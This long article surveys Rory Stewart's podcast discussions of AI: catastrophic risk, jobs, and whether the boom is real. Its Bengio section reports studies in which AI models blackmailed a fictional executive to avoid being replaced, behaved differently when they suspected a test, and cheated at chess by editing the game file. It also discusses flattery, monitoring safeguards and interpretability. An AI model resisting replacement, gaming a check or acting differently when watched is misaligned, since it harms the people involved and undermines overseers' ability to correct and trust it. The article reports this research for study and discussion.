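# Rory Stewart on AI risk and governance

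## Rory Stewart's career and his record of speaking about AI

Rory Stewart (born 1973) is a British writer, broadcaster and academic, and a former diplomat, Conservative Member of Parliament and government minister. Since March 2022 he has presented The Rest Is Politics, a current affairs podcast, with Alastair Campbell, who ran communications for Tony Blair's Labour government. Artificial intelligence has become a regular subject of the podcast, and in December 2025 Stewart began a separate series about it for paying members. He has no technical training and never held a ministerial post with responsibility for technology. He brings to the subject his experience of governments, including some that failed to achieve their aims.

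### From the Foreign Office to the podcast

After Oxford, Stewart joined the Foreign Office, which posted him to Jakarta in 1997 and to Montenegro in 1999, just after the Kosovo war. In 2000 he took leave to walk across Asia, a journey of more than eighteen months that ended with 36 days crossing Afghanistan alone. His book about the Afghan stretch, *The Places in Between*, became a bestseller.

In 2003 the Coalition Provisional Authority, through which the United States and its allies ran Iraq after the invasion, made Stewart, then thirty, deputy coordinator of the southern province of Maysan. His job included holding elections, settling tribal disputes and running development projects. In May 2004 a militia besieged the compound he commanded in Nasiriyah. He supported the war at first, but later concluded that the invasion was a mistake because the coalition had been unable to build a more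 humane and prosperous state. In 2009 he told the US Senate Foreign Relations Committee that President Obama's strategy in Afghanistan was "trying to do the impossible" and that a smaller force would achieve more, but he did not convince the senators.

Before entering Parliament, Stewart spent about three years in Kabul running Turquoise Mountain, a charity that restores old buildings and supports traditional crafts, and took a chair in human rights at Harvard. He was elected in May 2010 as the member for Penrith and The Border, a rural seat in the north-west of England. In 2014 MPs of all parties elected him chair of the Defence Select Committee. He became a minister in 2015 and remained one until July 2019.

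That summer he ran for Conservative leader, and so for prime minister, opposing leaving the European Union without a deal. Boris Johnson won, and Stewart resigned from the cabinet. He lost the party whip in September after voting to delay Brexit, left the party in October and did not defend his seat at the December election. He planned to run for mayor of London as an independent but withdrew in May 2020, after the pandemic had delayed the vote by a year.

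Since then he has mixed teaching, charity work and broadcasting. He was president of GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to people in poverty, from 2022 to 2023. He taught at Yale, first as a fellow and from January 2024 as a professor of grand strategy. In September 2026 he moved to the London School of Economics. According to LSE's *Rory Stewart appointed Professor in Practice*, his role is to connect the academic study of international relations with practical policy-making.

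The podcast, The Rest Is Politics, has given him a far larger audience than any of this. It normally comes out twice a week, with one episode discussing the news and another, "Question Time", answering listeners' questions. In January 2023 its producer, Goalhanger, added a sister podcast called Leading, which runs long interviews with politicians and other public figures. By late 2026 the main podcast had run to about 670 episodes. Channel 4 included the two hosts in its coverage of the 2024 general election. Shortly before that vote, the American journalist David Remnick interviewed Stewart for WNYC Studios' *Is Being a Politician the Worst Job in the World?* and introduced The Rest Is Politics as one of the most popular podcasts in the country. Remarks about AI on the podcast therefore reach many people who would never read a policy paper on the subject.

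### *Politics on the Edge*

In his memoir *Politics on the Edge*, published in September 2023, Stewart argues that standards in British public life have fallen, that central government makes too many decisions and that the civil service needs reform. Much of what he describes is a shortage of state capacity, meaning a government's practical ability to understand a problem, decide what to do and carry it out. Ministers arrive in departments they know little about and leave at about the time they begin to understand them, as his own postings illustrate.

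| Post | Held | Time in post |
|---|---|---|
| Junior minister for the environment and rural affairs | May 2015 to July 2016 | 14 months |
| Minister of state for international development | July 2016 to January 2018 | 18 months |
| Minister for Africa (jointly with the development post) | June 2017 to January 2018 | 7 months |
| Prisons minister | January 2018 to May 2019 | 16 months |
| Secretary of state for international development | May 2019 to July 2019 | 12 weeks |

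In 2016 Stewart became a development minister responsible for the Middle East and Asia, where he had lived and worked for years. Eleven months later Theresa May's government made him minister for Africa, and seven months after that it made him minister for prisons in England and Wales.

One scene from the book shows the pace at which ministers work. Stewart was working under Liz Truss, then environment secretary and later prime minister, and was responsible for the first draft of a 25-year plan for nature. When she asked how his weekend had been, he told her that his father had died. By his account, Truss paused, nodded, and asked when the plan would be ready.

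Stewart's best example of another way of working came from his time as prisons minister. Violence and drug use were rising, so he chose ten of the worst jails and focused on basic measures such as searching people at the gate, installing scanners and mending broken windows through which drugs came in. In August 2018 he publicly promised to resign if violence and drugs in those ten jails had not fallen within a year. Both fell, but he was promoted to the cabinet three months before the year was up, so despite his pledge he was not in post to answer for the result.

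As floods minister, Stewart acknowledged that an extra £700 million for flood defence was the result of a "political calculation" and might not be spent where the usual value-for-money tests would direct it. A parliamentary committee criticised him for this. He also introduced the five pence charge on plastic bags in England in October 2015, and use of the bags fell by 85 per cent. The charge was simple for shops to apply at the till and required little expertise in Whitehall. Few proposals for governing AI are as easy to administer, but the charge shows that a state with the weaknesses Stewart describes can still make a rule that changes behaviour.

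Reviewers mostly admired the memoir. In October 2023, the foreign-policy institute Chatham House devoted an episode of its podcast, *Independent Thinking*, to Stewart's criticisms of the British state. Joyce McMillan praised the memoir in *The Scotsman*, but thought that Stewart's distrust of every ideology kept him from explaining why the system had decayed, and that he was better at setting out problems than at solving them. Her criticism is also relevant to AI. A former minister who believes that government understands too little and forgets too quickly has good reason to worry about a technology that changes every few months, but has a harder time saying which part of that government should take charge of it.

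### The interviews and the AI series

Stewart's record of speaking about AI effectively begins on 28 August 2023, about two weeks before his memoir came out. In Leading's *Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), he and Campbell interviewed a co-founder of DeepMind, the London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014. The interview came nine weeks before the British government held its AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. After that, AI came up occasionally among other subjects. On 23 July 2025, for example, The Rest Is Politics' *Murdoch, Epstein, and AI Billionaires* (2025) covered it alongside Jeffrey Epstein and votes for sixteen-year-olds. In the episode description, the producers ask how dangerous AI is in an unregulated world of "tech bro billionaires".

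Stewart's longest treatment of AI is The Rest Is Politics' members' series, which he also calls "The Rest Is AI". It opened on 12 December 2025 with *How Will AI Change The World?* (2025), followed a week later by *Will AI Take Our Jobs?* (2025). On 15 January 2026, *Will AI End Humanity?* (2026) featured Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of the methods behind modern AI who now warns of its dangers. Ten days later, *What If the AI Revolution Isn’t Real?* (2026) offered a contrasting view from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who expects AI to spread more slowly and less dramatically than its makers suppose. On 5 March, *The Future of Warfare* (2026) covered military uses of AI, Europe's dependence on American AI, and the rival American developers Anthropic and OpenAI.

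Stewart presents the series with Matt Clifford, not Campbell. The producers did not name Clifford in their texts for the December episodes, describing him only as a former government adviser on AI who wrote the AI Action Plan. Clifford is an entrepreneur and investor who in 2011 co-founded Entrepreneur First, a London company that selects promising individuals, helps them start technology businesses and takes a stake in those businesses. He was also the first chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which the British government set up to fund ambitious and risky science.

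In 2023 the Conservative prime minister Rishi Sunak made Clifford one of two representatives who prepared the Bletchley summit, which meant persuading governments and AI companies to attend and to agree on something. Clifford then wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan for Keir Starmer's Labour government, which published it in January 2025. The plan has fifty recommendations and is mostly about growth through more computing power in Britain, better access to public data and faster use of AI in public services. Clifford advised Starmer on carrying it out until that summer.

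Clifford, Stewart's guide to the subject, knows the companies and the officials at first hand and has taken part in an international effort on AI safety. He also has money in technology start-ups, and his name is on the government's plan to use more AI. That doesn't make him wrong, and the series would probably have been poorer without an insider. But his interests matter when the conversation turns to whether the boom is sound or Britain's policy is any good, because he has a stake in both.

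### AI in the weekly episodes of 2026

After March, Stewart and Campbell discussed AI more and more often on their regular podcast, The Rest Is Politics. The winter's episodes had dealt largely with what the technology might do, but from spring onwards they focused more on the people and states that control it. On 30 April, in *Are American Tech Billionaires Threatening British Democracy?* (2026), the hosts discussed why the British government was giving more work to Palantir, an American data-analysis company whose published manifesto had alarmed some readers. On 3 June they discussed Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI in *The Pope’s AI Warning and Alastair Reacts to Blair’s Attack* (2026), and on 23 July the contest between the US and China in *The US-China AI Arms Race and Badenoch vs. Rory’s Centrism* (2026).

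In the autumn, the podcasts turned more directly to the control of AI systems themselves. *Who Really Benefits from AI and Will Data Centres Decide the Midterms?* (2026), released on 2 September, covered the American backlash against data centres and an AI system that had cheated, tried to hide it and tried to break into another company's website. Suleyman, by then head of AI at Microsoft, returned on 28 September for Leading's 208th episode, which discussed whether AI is conscious, can remain subordinate to people and should have legal rights. In mid-November, The Rest Is Politics gave part of one episode to cyberattacks accelerated by AI, and part of another to whether American technology billionaires were beyond all control.

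### What Stewart can be held to

Most of this long list is weaker evidence of Stewart's opinions than its length suggests. Only paying members can hear the full episodes of the AI series, and the public gets a free excerpt of each. The excerpts run 14 minutes for the opening episode, 18 for the one on jobs, 18 for the Bengio interview and 20 for the conversation with Narayanan. An excerpt from the start of an interview tends to contain the presenters' opening questions and the guest's first answers. A listener without a subscription would not know if Stewart changed his mind or pressed an objection in the second half.

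Transcripts are a further difficulty because software produces many of them, and it can merge two speakers or attribute one man's sentence to the other. These errors are serious with Stewart and Clifford because one is often asking the other about a worry, and a swapped label can make the question read as an assertion.

Producers write the episode descriptions to attract listeners, and nearly all the sentences in them are unattributed questions. One in the description of the Bengio episode is "If there is even a 1% chance that AI could destroy us ..." Stewart may think a 1% chance is too high, or he may simply have wanted to hear Bengio's answer. The description of the June episode on the Pope attributes an opinion to Stewart about Tony Blair's politics, but its line on whether the Pope is doing more than any Western government to hold Silicon Valley to account is unattributed.

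Episode descriptions can also be wrong. For the first episode of the AI series, the producers wrote that investment in AI had grown a billionfold in twelve years. At that rate, an industry that now took in a trillion dollars would have started with a thousand. Somebody probably confused investment with the computing used to train the largest models, which did grow by roughly that factor over a similar period. The best evidence of Stewart's beliefs is what he says himself at length, and he has said more about some parts of the subject than others.

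## Could AI be catastrophic? The Suleyman and Bengio interviews

Stewart directly addressed whether AI could cause a catastrophe in two interviews, one with Mustafa Suleyman on Leading in August 2023 and one with Yoshua Bengio in the AI series in January 2026. Both guests helped build the technology they warn about. Suleyman wrote mostly about powerful tools spreading to people who will misuse them, while Bengio's greater fear is that the systems will pursue aims nobody meant to give them. Either could become an existential risk, meaning one that could kill all of humanity or permanently ruin its future.

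### Suleyman and the containment problem

Suleyman grew up around the Caledonian Road in north London. He dropped out of Oxford to help start a telephone counselling service and co-founded DeepMind at 26. After a decade there he became a vice president at Google, responsible for AI products and policy. By August 2023 he was running a start-up, Inflection AI. According to 80,000 Hours, a careers charity that interviewed him on its podcast that summer, Inflection wanted its chatbot, Pi, to become a mix of therapist, friend, business consultant and assistant. The charity asked him whether it was dangerous for Inflection to train models far larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best.

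That question is more pointed now that Suleyman leads one of the projects that governments would watch under his own book's proposals. He joined Microsoft in March 2024 to run its consumer AI business and later launched a team to build superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at every task. The Mishal Husain Show covered the launch in *Mustafa Suleyman Isn’t Like Everyone Else in Silicon Valley*.

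In *The Coming Wave* (September 2023), Suleyman and Bhaskar call the task of keeping control over powerful technologies "the containment problem". They argue that useful inventions nearly always spread. Demand for a successful invention brings competition, which makes it cheaper, until its creator has no say in what people do with it. A passage that appears in From the Heart of Europe's blog post about the book gives two examples. Thomas Edison meant the phonograph to record people's thoughts and help the blind, and disliked its use for music. Alfred Nobel intended his explosives only for mining and building railways.

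Suleyman and Bhaskar think AI and synthetic biology, the engineering of living things, will be harder to contain than earlier inventions. Both improve quickly and have many uses, and both could let a small group do damage that once required an army. AI can also act with less and less human direction. Stopping alone is hard, because states fear falling behind their rivals, companies want the profits and scientists want the credit.

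Nuclear weapons are a counterexample, since only nine states have them more than eighty years after Hiroshima. But a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which is expensive to make and hard to hide, whereas anyone can copy a finished AI model onto a disk. Training the largest models does require huge numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers, which gives governments something to control. They have much less to control once a developer has released the model.

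The book's central dilemma follows from this. If powerful tools are open to everyone, sooner or later someone will use them to cause a catastrophe, but a state could prevent every misuse only by watching everybody, which would be dystopian. Suleyman and Bhaskar look for a narrow path between the two, and they doubt that today's weak governments can find it. Their doubt about government is close to Stewart's own subject. As a minister, he saw how little his department knew about its own prisons, so he would probably accept that it might struggle to deal with engineered pathogens.

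Suleyman and Bhaskar's proposals for controlling AI are less convincing than their account of the problem. Publishers Weekly's *The Coming Wave* (2023) picked out two of the book's ten steps for keeping AI under control: a "bulletproof off switch" and government licences for the most advanced systems. An off switch helps an owner who wants to stop a system, but it doesn't stop a copy held by someone who wants to keep it running. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI's Wave* called the book "informative and bold" but "ultimately unsatisfying". Suleyman and Bhaskar spend many chapters showing that societies almost never contain a useful technology, so they need a stronger explanation of why societies would succeed this time.

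### Pessimism, politics and jobs

The interview lasted about an hour, followed by the hosts' closing debrief. According to the chapter list Leading published with the video, it opened with what technology is and how to define AI, turned to Suleyman's pessimism after twelve minutes, and then spent nine minutes on politics. The longest section, on the future of AI, lasted more than sixteen minutes. A three-minute section near the end covered jobs.

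Suleyman did not entirely accept the label of pessimist. In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he described "pessimism aversion", the tendency of people in his industry to avoid thinking about bad possibilities because they are unpleasant, and said he had experienced it throughout his career. In his view, someone can expect great benefits from AI and still think it might end in disaster, and the size of the benefits is part of why it is hard to stop.

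In the week after the Leading interview, Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023) reported that he was also trying to persuade Silicon Valley and Washington that governments should license powerful systems, for the sake of humanity's survival. This was an unusual request from the head of a company that would have needed a licence. Critics of licensing point out that a large, well-funded developer can afford the paperwork more easily than its smaller competitors, so a sincere safety proposal may also benefit its proposer's business.

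Suleyman's forecasts about jobs have become much bolder. Fortune (2024) reported that he distinguished between AI that makes existing work more efficient, often by replacing the people who do it, and AI that makes new kinds of work possible. He expected the technology to "augment us" for a couple of decades and called its longer-term effect an open question. In February 2026 he told the *Financial Times* that AI would take over white-collar work, including that of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketers, within 12 to 18 months, which means between February and August 2027. A sceptical commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) compared coverage of this forecast to tabloid stories about giant sharks. Suleyman's timeline shortened this much in about two years, which is a reason to treat his dates with more caution than his account of how technologies spread.

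### Bengio and the blackmail test

Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for their work on neural networks, the method behind modern AI. In 2023 he began warning publicly that the technology might escape human control. GZERO Media's *AI's existential risks* presents his argument that even a small chance of catastrophe would justify great caution. He also thinks people exaggerate the split among scientists. LeCun is far less alarmed than he is, but Bengio thinks they differ partly over how soon the danger might come.

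In the free excerpt of his conversation with Stewart and Clifford, they discussed a test in which an AI agent, a system that pursues a goal by taking a series of actions, blackmails an executive to stop him replacing it. Anthropic ran this test using an entirely fictional scenario and published it in June 2025 as *Agentic Misalignment*. The researchers gave a model control of a company's email account and told it to promote American industrial competitiveness. From the emails, the model could learn that an executive called Kyle Johnson planned to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon and install a replacement with different goals. Other emails revealed that Johnson was having an affair, but nobody told the model to threaten him.

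Anthropic ran the test on sixteen models from several developers, a hundred times each. Claude Opus 4, Anthropic's best model at the time, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash both resorted to blackmail in 96 per cent of runs. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta did so in 80 per cent, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79 per cent. Blackmail almost disappeared in versions of the story where the company's plans did not conflict with the model's goal and nobody threatened to replace it. Either the conflict or the threat alone was enough to produce blackmail in some models. Explicit instructions not to do such things helped, but in one comparison they only cut the rate from 96 to 37 per cent.

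Critics objected that the scenario was contrived. Unlike an ordinary inbox, this one contained little besides a shutdown deadline and a guilty secret, and the researchers had deliberately closed off the gentler options. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may simply continue the story it is given. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute, compared research of this kind with 1970s attempts to teach apes language, in which enthusiastic scientists read too much into striking anecdotes and ran too few controls.

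Anthropic conceded much of this and said it knew of no such case in real use. One of its results supports the critics. When the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test, it blackmailed Johnson in 55 per cent of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in under 7 per cent of those where it concluded that it was in a test. The same result also weakens the case for dismissing the study, because a model that was only playing along with an obvious fiction should have blackmailed more often when it recognised the fiction.

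The percentages therefore don't predict how often an AI office assistant will blackmail its employer. But they do show that several companies had unintentionally trained models that would knowingly harm someone to reach a goal under certain kinds of pressure.

Anthropic reported almost no such behaviour from a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in September 2025. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), it said that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, had achieved a perfect score on the blackmail test. This is progress on a known problem, but the test was famous by then. Sonnet 4.5's output often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test, and when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with that suspicion, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Good scores may therefore partly reflect a model's ability to recognise a test.

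### Why a model would deceive

Stewart's own explanation for deceptive models was that users reward flattery, so the models learn to tell people what they want to hear. There is good evidence for this. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues showed in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that raters sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT that praised almost anything users wrote. The company said it had given too much weight to users' immediate reactions.

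Bengio replied that two other causes matter more: the imitation of human writing and reinforcement learning. A language model first learns by predicting the next word in enormous amounts of text. The people in that text lie, bargain and try to stay alive, and many stories in it describe machines that do the same. In reinforcement learning, the developer then sets the model tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high score. If deceiving the grader raises the score, the training strengthens deception. A system can also complete almost any task more easily if nobody switches it off, so it could learn to avoid shutdown even if nobody rewards self-preservation directly.

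The blackmail test fits Bengio's account better than Stewart's. Stewart's explains why a chatbot would praise a bad business plan, but not why it would threaten Johnson, who was very unlikely to welcome the threat or rate it highly. Anthropic's later work also supports the part of Bengio's account about imitation. In *Teaching Claude Why*, the company traced the behaviour mainly to internet text that portrays AI as evil and anxious to survive, and found that training on stories about well-behaved AI reduced it.

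Stewart also suggested that a system that plays chess well must in some sense "want" to win. The word is useful as long as it describes behaviour and not feelings. A chess program compares the positions it could reach and picks the move that gives it the best chance of winning. If the opponent blocks one plan, it finds another. Someone playing against it will predict its moves better by assuming that it wants to win than by studying its code, whether or not the program feels anything.

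The difficulty comes when the system can do more than move pieces. In early 2025 Palisade Research, an American group that looks for dangerous behaviour in AI, asked language models to beat a much stronger chess program and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of games, and DeepSeek-R1 in 11 per cent. Their attempts included editing the file that recorded the position. The researchers had asked for a win without saying it must be fair, which a person would have understood.

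The excerpt then explained why nobody can simply open the system up and check what it is trying to do. Programmers can read the instructions they write for a conventional program, but a neural network contains billions of numbers, which training has adjusted little by little until the outputs come out right. An engineer can look at every number without learning why the network produced a particular word, because no single number represents an intention and each contributes to many different answers.

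Asking the model for its reasons is not reliable either. When Anthropic's researchers traced how a Claude model added 36 and 59, they found one pathway estimating the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. It had learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it. Researchers can now follow some computations of this sort, but they are a long way from certifying that a large model has no hidden aim.

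### Bengio's safer predictor

Bengio proposes supervising the agents with a different kind of system, which he and his colleagues call "Scientist AI" in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). It would have no goals in the world and would only estimate how likely statements are to be true. It would treat human writing as evidence to explain rather than a model to copy. If it processed an email insisting that a product is safe, it should infer that somebody wrote those words, and then look for explanations of why. Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 to develop the idea. That October he supported a call, published by the Future of Life Institute, to prohibit superintelligence until it is reliably safe and has public support, and said that scientists must learn to design systems "fundamentally incapable of harming people".

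As a safeguard, the predictor would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action will cause serious harm. The safeguard would block the action if the estimate exceeded a fixed threshold.

Suppose a hospital's agent wants to delete a folder to free up space, and the hospital has set the threshold at 1 per cent. The predictor thinks it 95 per cent likely that the folder holds duplicates, in which case deletion has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing harm. It gives a 5 per cent probability to the folder holding the only copy of some patients' records, which would raise the chance of harm to 90 per cent. The overall estimate is

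0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.046,

or about 4.6 per cent, so the safeguard blocks the deletion. If the agent then offers to back up the folder first, the chance of harm might fall to 0.1 per cent in both cases, and the action would go ahead.

With a threshold of 5 per cent, a safeguard that used the average would have allowed the original deletion, despite a one in twenty chance that it was disastrous. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio and colleagues therefore study a more cautious rule, which judges an action by the worst of the explanations that remain plausible. That rule would put the deletion's estimated risk at 90 per cent. However, a cautious safeguard also blocks many harmless actions, and its owner may be tempted to switch it off.

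Small risks also add up. An agent that takes a thousand actions, each with a 0.9 per cent chance of harm, will stay below a 1 per cent threshold every time and still cause nine harmful events on average. Somebody has to define harm, too. Deleting records is an easy case, but it is much less clear whether the predictor should count a lost job or a misleading political advertisement as harm.

A harder objection is that a very good predictor is close to being an agent. A user could ask which of a thousand plans is most likely to make a company rich, carry out the top answer and ask again. Bengio's design removes the system's own motives but not its owner's, so Suleyman's problem of misuse remains. The design also doesn't oblige a developer in a hurry to install the safeguard. Its main attraction is that it relies on accurate estimates of harm, which researchers can at least partly test, rather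 than on giving a powerful agent perfect values.

### How worried Stewart is

Stewart's clearest early comment on the danger is his endorsement of Suleyman's book. On the page of its publisher, Penguin, he calls it "realistic, tough-minded" and praises it for "charting a meaningful course between AI catastrophe and dystopia". Part of this praise was already on the jacket in a print file dated 4 August 2023, more than three weeks before the interview came out, so he was questioning a man whose warning he had publicly recommended. Endorsements tend to be generous, and this one borrows its main phrase from the publisher's own summary, where the question is whether humanity can find a path "between catastrophe and dystopia". Still, calling the book realistic shows that Stewart took the danger seriously in 2023, though not how probable he thought it was.

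Bengio argues that even a small chance of disaster demands great caution. Stewart gave him an episode, but that does not mean Stewart shares this view. The series also includes an episode with Narayanan, who disagrees with Bengio.

Stewart's questions to Bengio suggest that he accepts that deceptive AI is a real problem and wants to know how it works. His own first explanation, that models deceive because customers like flattery, was less frightening than Bengio's. If it is right, a company can change what it rewards, and a government can penalise a company that refuses, much as it would with any other product that harms the people who enjoy it. The causes Bengio gives lie in how developers make every large model, so correcting them would mean changing that method.

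## Jobs, inequality and whether the AI boom is real

Stewart and Clifford spent the first two episodes of the AI series on money and work, before discussing catastrophe with Bengio. For the opening episode, in December 2025, The Rest Is Politics asked how AI would change the way people live and earn over the next decade, whether investment in it would pay off or was a bubble, and why so few people were paying attention. In the description of the second, The Rest Is Politics (2025) asked whether any job was safe. The worries about a bubble and about job losses partly conflict. If AI could replace much of the workforce, it might be worth what investors are paying for it, and if they have badly overpaid, many jobs are probably safer than they look.

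### A law firm without juniors

The second episode included an argument that AI threatens junior lawyers in law firms before senior partners. Junior lawyers spend much of their time searching documents, looking up precedents and drafting standard contracts, and AI can do a lot of that. Senior partners sell judgment and contacts. Clients want to know whether to fight or settle, and they value a lawyer who knows the people on the other side.

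The transcript does not name the speaker, so the argument could be Stewart's or Clifford's.

But trainees learn by doing the routine work. A trainee who reads four hundred leases learns to spot an odd clause, and fifteen years later a client pays for that skill. Suppose a firm takes on twenty trainees a year and, ten years later, makes two of them partners to replace two who retire. If it cuts its intake to five, it immediately saves fifteen salaries, but a decade later it runs short of partners because the same rate of promotion produces only one every two years.

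No single firm has much reason to prevent this. A firm that trains juniors can lose them to a competitor that didn't train its own. Clients used to cover part of the training cost by paying for juniors' hours, but they are unlikely to keep paying for hours that software has made unnecessary. The profession could therefore run short of experienced people even if every firm makes a sensible decision.

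Some people in the professions already worry about this. On a World Economic Forum podcast, Peter Brown of the accountancy firm PwC UK asked how entry-level workers would gain skills that their predecessors had learned by doing the work and watching others do it. Thomson Reuters, which sells software to lawyers, wrote of five hours gained each week but also warned that AI was "hollowing out the entry-level experience". As a vendor, it has an obvious reason to talk up the time savings, but less reason to invent the warning. In Leeds University Business School's *The two forces driving legal tech growth*, a researcher who wanted representative data instead of hype also said that some entry-level legal jobs were becoming open to automation.

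In the same month as the episode, Legal Cheek's *Barrister says that AI will completely destroy the legal profession* (2025) carried a warning to students against taking on "a lifetime of debt" for a job that might be gone in ten years. It also quoted Julian Taylor, senior partner of the law firm Simmons & Simmons, who insisted that people rigorously review whatever AI produces. Taylor's rule keeps some lawyers employed, but it doesn't solve the training problem, because someone who has never drafted a lease will struggle to spot a bad one.

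It is less certain that juniors need this kind of drudgery. Victorian law clerks copied documents by hand, and the profession still produced senior lawyers after the typewriter arrived. AI may even help beginners learn. In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed about 5,000 customer-support agents, some of whom had an AI assistant that suggested replies. The assistant raised the number of problems they resolved per hour by 15 per cent on average, and by about 30 per cent for the less experienced. Agents who had used it still did better during software failures, so they had apparently learned something from it.

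A study of Polish doctors points the other way. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), looked at experienced specialists who had started using AI to find growths in the bowel. When they worked without it, they found potentially precancerous growths in 22 per cent of examinations, down from 28 per cent before AI was introduced. Other changes at the clinics might explain some of the drop, but it is still a warning for law firms, because these doctors were already skilled, while trainee lawyers would still have to learn.

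The law-firm argument also assumes that good judgment will remain scarce. If AI learns to advise well on whether to settle a case, firms won't need the senior lawyers they failed to train. Senior lawyers' contacts may stay valuable for longer, since many clients will want a person they can trust and can sue if the advice is bad.

### Narayanan's slow revolution

Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who joined Stewart and Clifford in January 2026, doubts that changes like these will come quickly. He and Sayash Kapoor make the case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They use "normal" to describe even technologies as important as electricity. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people remaining in control of it.

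Their argument depends on separating capability, reliability and adoption. An AI system is capable of a task if it can do it at all, and reliable if it does it correctly nearly every time. Adoption happens when organisations change how they work to use it. GPT-4 could pass a bar exam in 2023, but answering exam questions is different from a lawyer's daily work.

A little arithmetic shows why the gap between capability and reliability matters. If a job has twenty steps and a system gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, it completes the whole job correctly with probability

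0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36.

The figure rises to 0.82 at 99 per cent per step, and to 0.98 at 99.9 per cent. A company can give an impressive demonstration with the first system, but a hospital would need something better than the third. Real agents can catch some of their own mistakes, so the calculation understates their reliability, though they can also build on an early error without noticing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor give an example from medicine, a tool made by the American hospital-software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly predicting what doctors already suspected. For similar reasons, agencies that assess criminal risk or child maltreatment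 mostly use simple statistical methods that are decades old. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that in these fields "AI diffusion lags decades behind innovation."

Even a reliable technology takes time to absorb. The first factories to use electricity often replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor and gained little. The large gains came after owners rearranged the whole building around small motors at each machine, which took about forty years. In a Carnegie Endowment podcast, Kapoor gave radiology as a modern example of slow and fragmented change. Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but demand for them is still strong.

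One objection is that electricity needed new wires and machines, while AI reaches people through computers they already own. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that access is a poor measure of adoption. They cite a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but its use amounted to between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours. A stronger objection is that AI, unlike electric motors, might help with its own adoption by rewriting old software and redesigning the work around it.

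It is unclear whether Narayanan persuaded Stewart. The producers of The Rest Is Politics conceded a good part of Narayanan's case when they asked, in their description of the episode, whether a technology "this unreliable" could really reshape civilisation, but Stewart didn't write that phrase. His podcasts gave AI more time after that conversation, so he evidently didn't conclude that it was a passing fashion, and Narayanan doesn't think it is one either. They could agree that AI matters a great deal and still disagree by decades about when its effects will be felt.

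### The evidence by late 2026

Models have improved much faster since those episodes than most people expected. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked eighteen months of forecasts, including his own. He had been more bullish than most, but predicted that AI would score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 per cent by September. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which weakens the argument that AI is unreliable, at least in programming.

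Adoption has been slower, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. A quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), although the share is above 60 per cent among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent used it daily. According to The Transcript Desk's *Anthropic's Co-Founder and Top Economist on Doing Research at the AI Frontier*, even two senior people at Anthropic discussed how slowly its models' abilities were spreading through the economy.

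The effect on productivity is harder to find. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37 per cent. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman called the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large". The evidence so far is what one would expect if AI were overrated, but also if companies were still at the stage of replacing the steam engine.

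Call centres are a useful test because so much of their work is routine conversation. *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026), by the data firm Revelio Labs, reports that global call-centre employment is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. The decline ended more than ten years of growth, but at about 2 per cent a year it is much slower than the replacement of office workers that Suleyman has forecast. In the Philippines, the industry's association says its firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025.

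The most detailed figures on entry-level jobs are older and come from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), in which Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used American payroll records. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent relative to less exposed ones since late 2022. Older workers in the same occupations had seen no such fall. The pattern resembles the one in the law-firm argument, but the rise in interest rates in 2022 and the end of a hiring spree at technology companies may also have contributed. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found almost no effect on pay or hours in eleven Danish occupations, including law and customer support.

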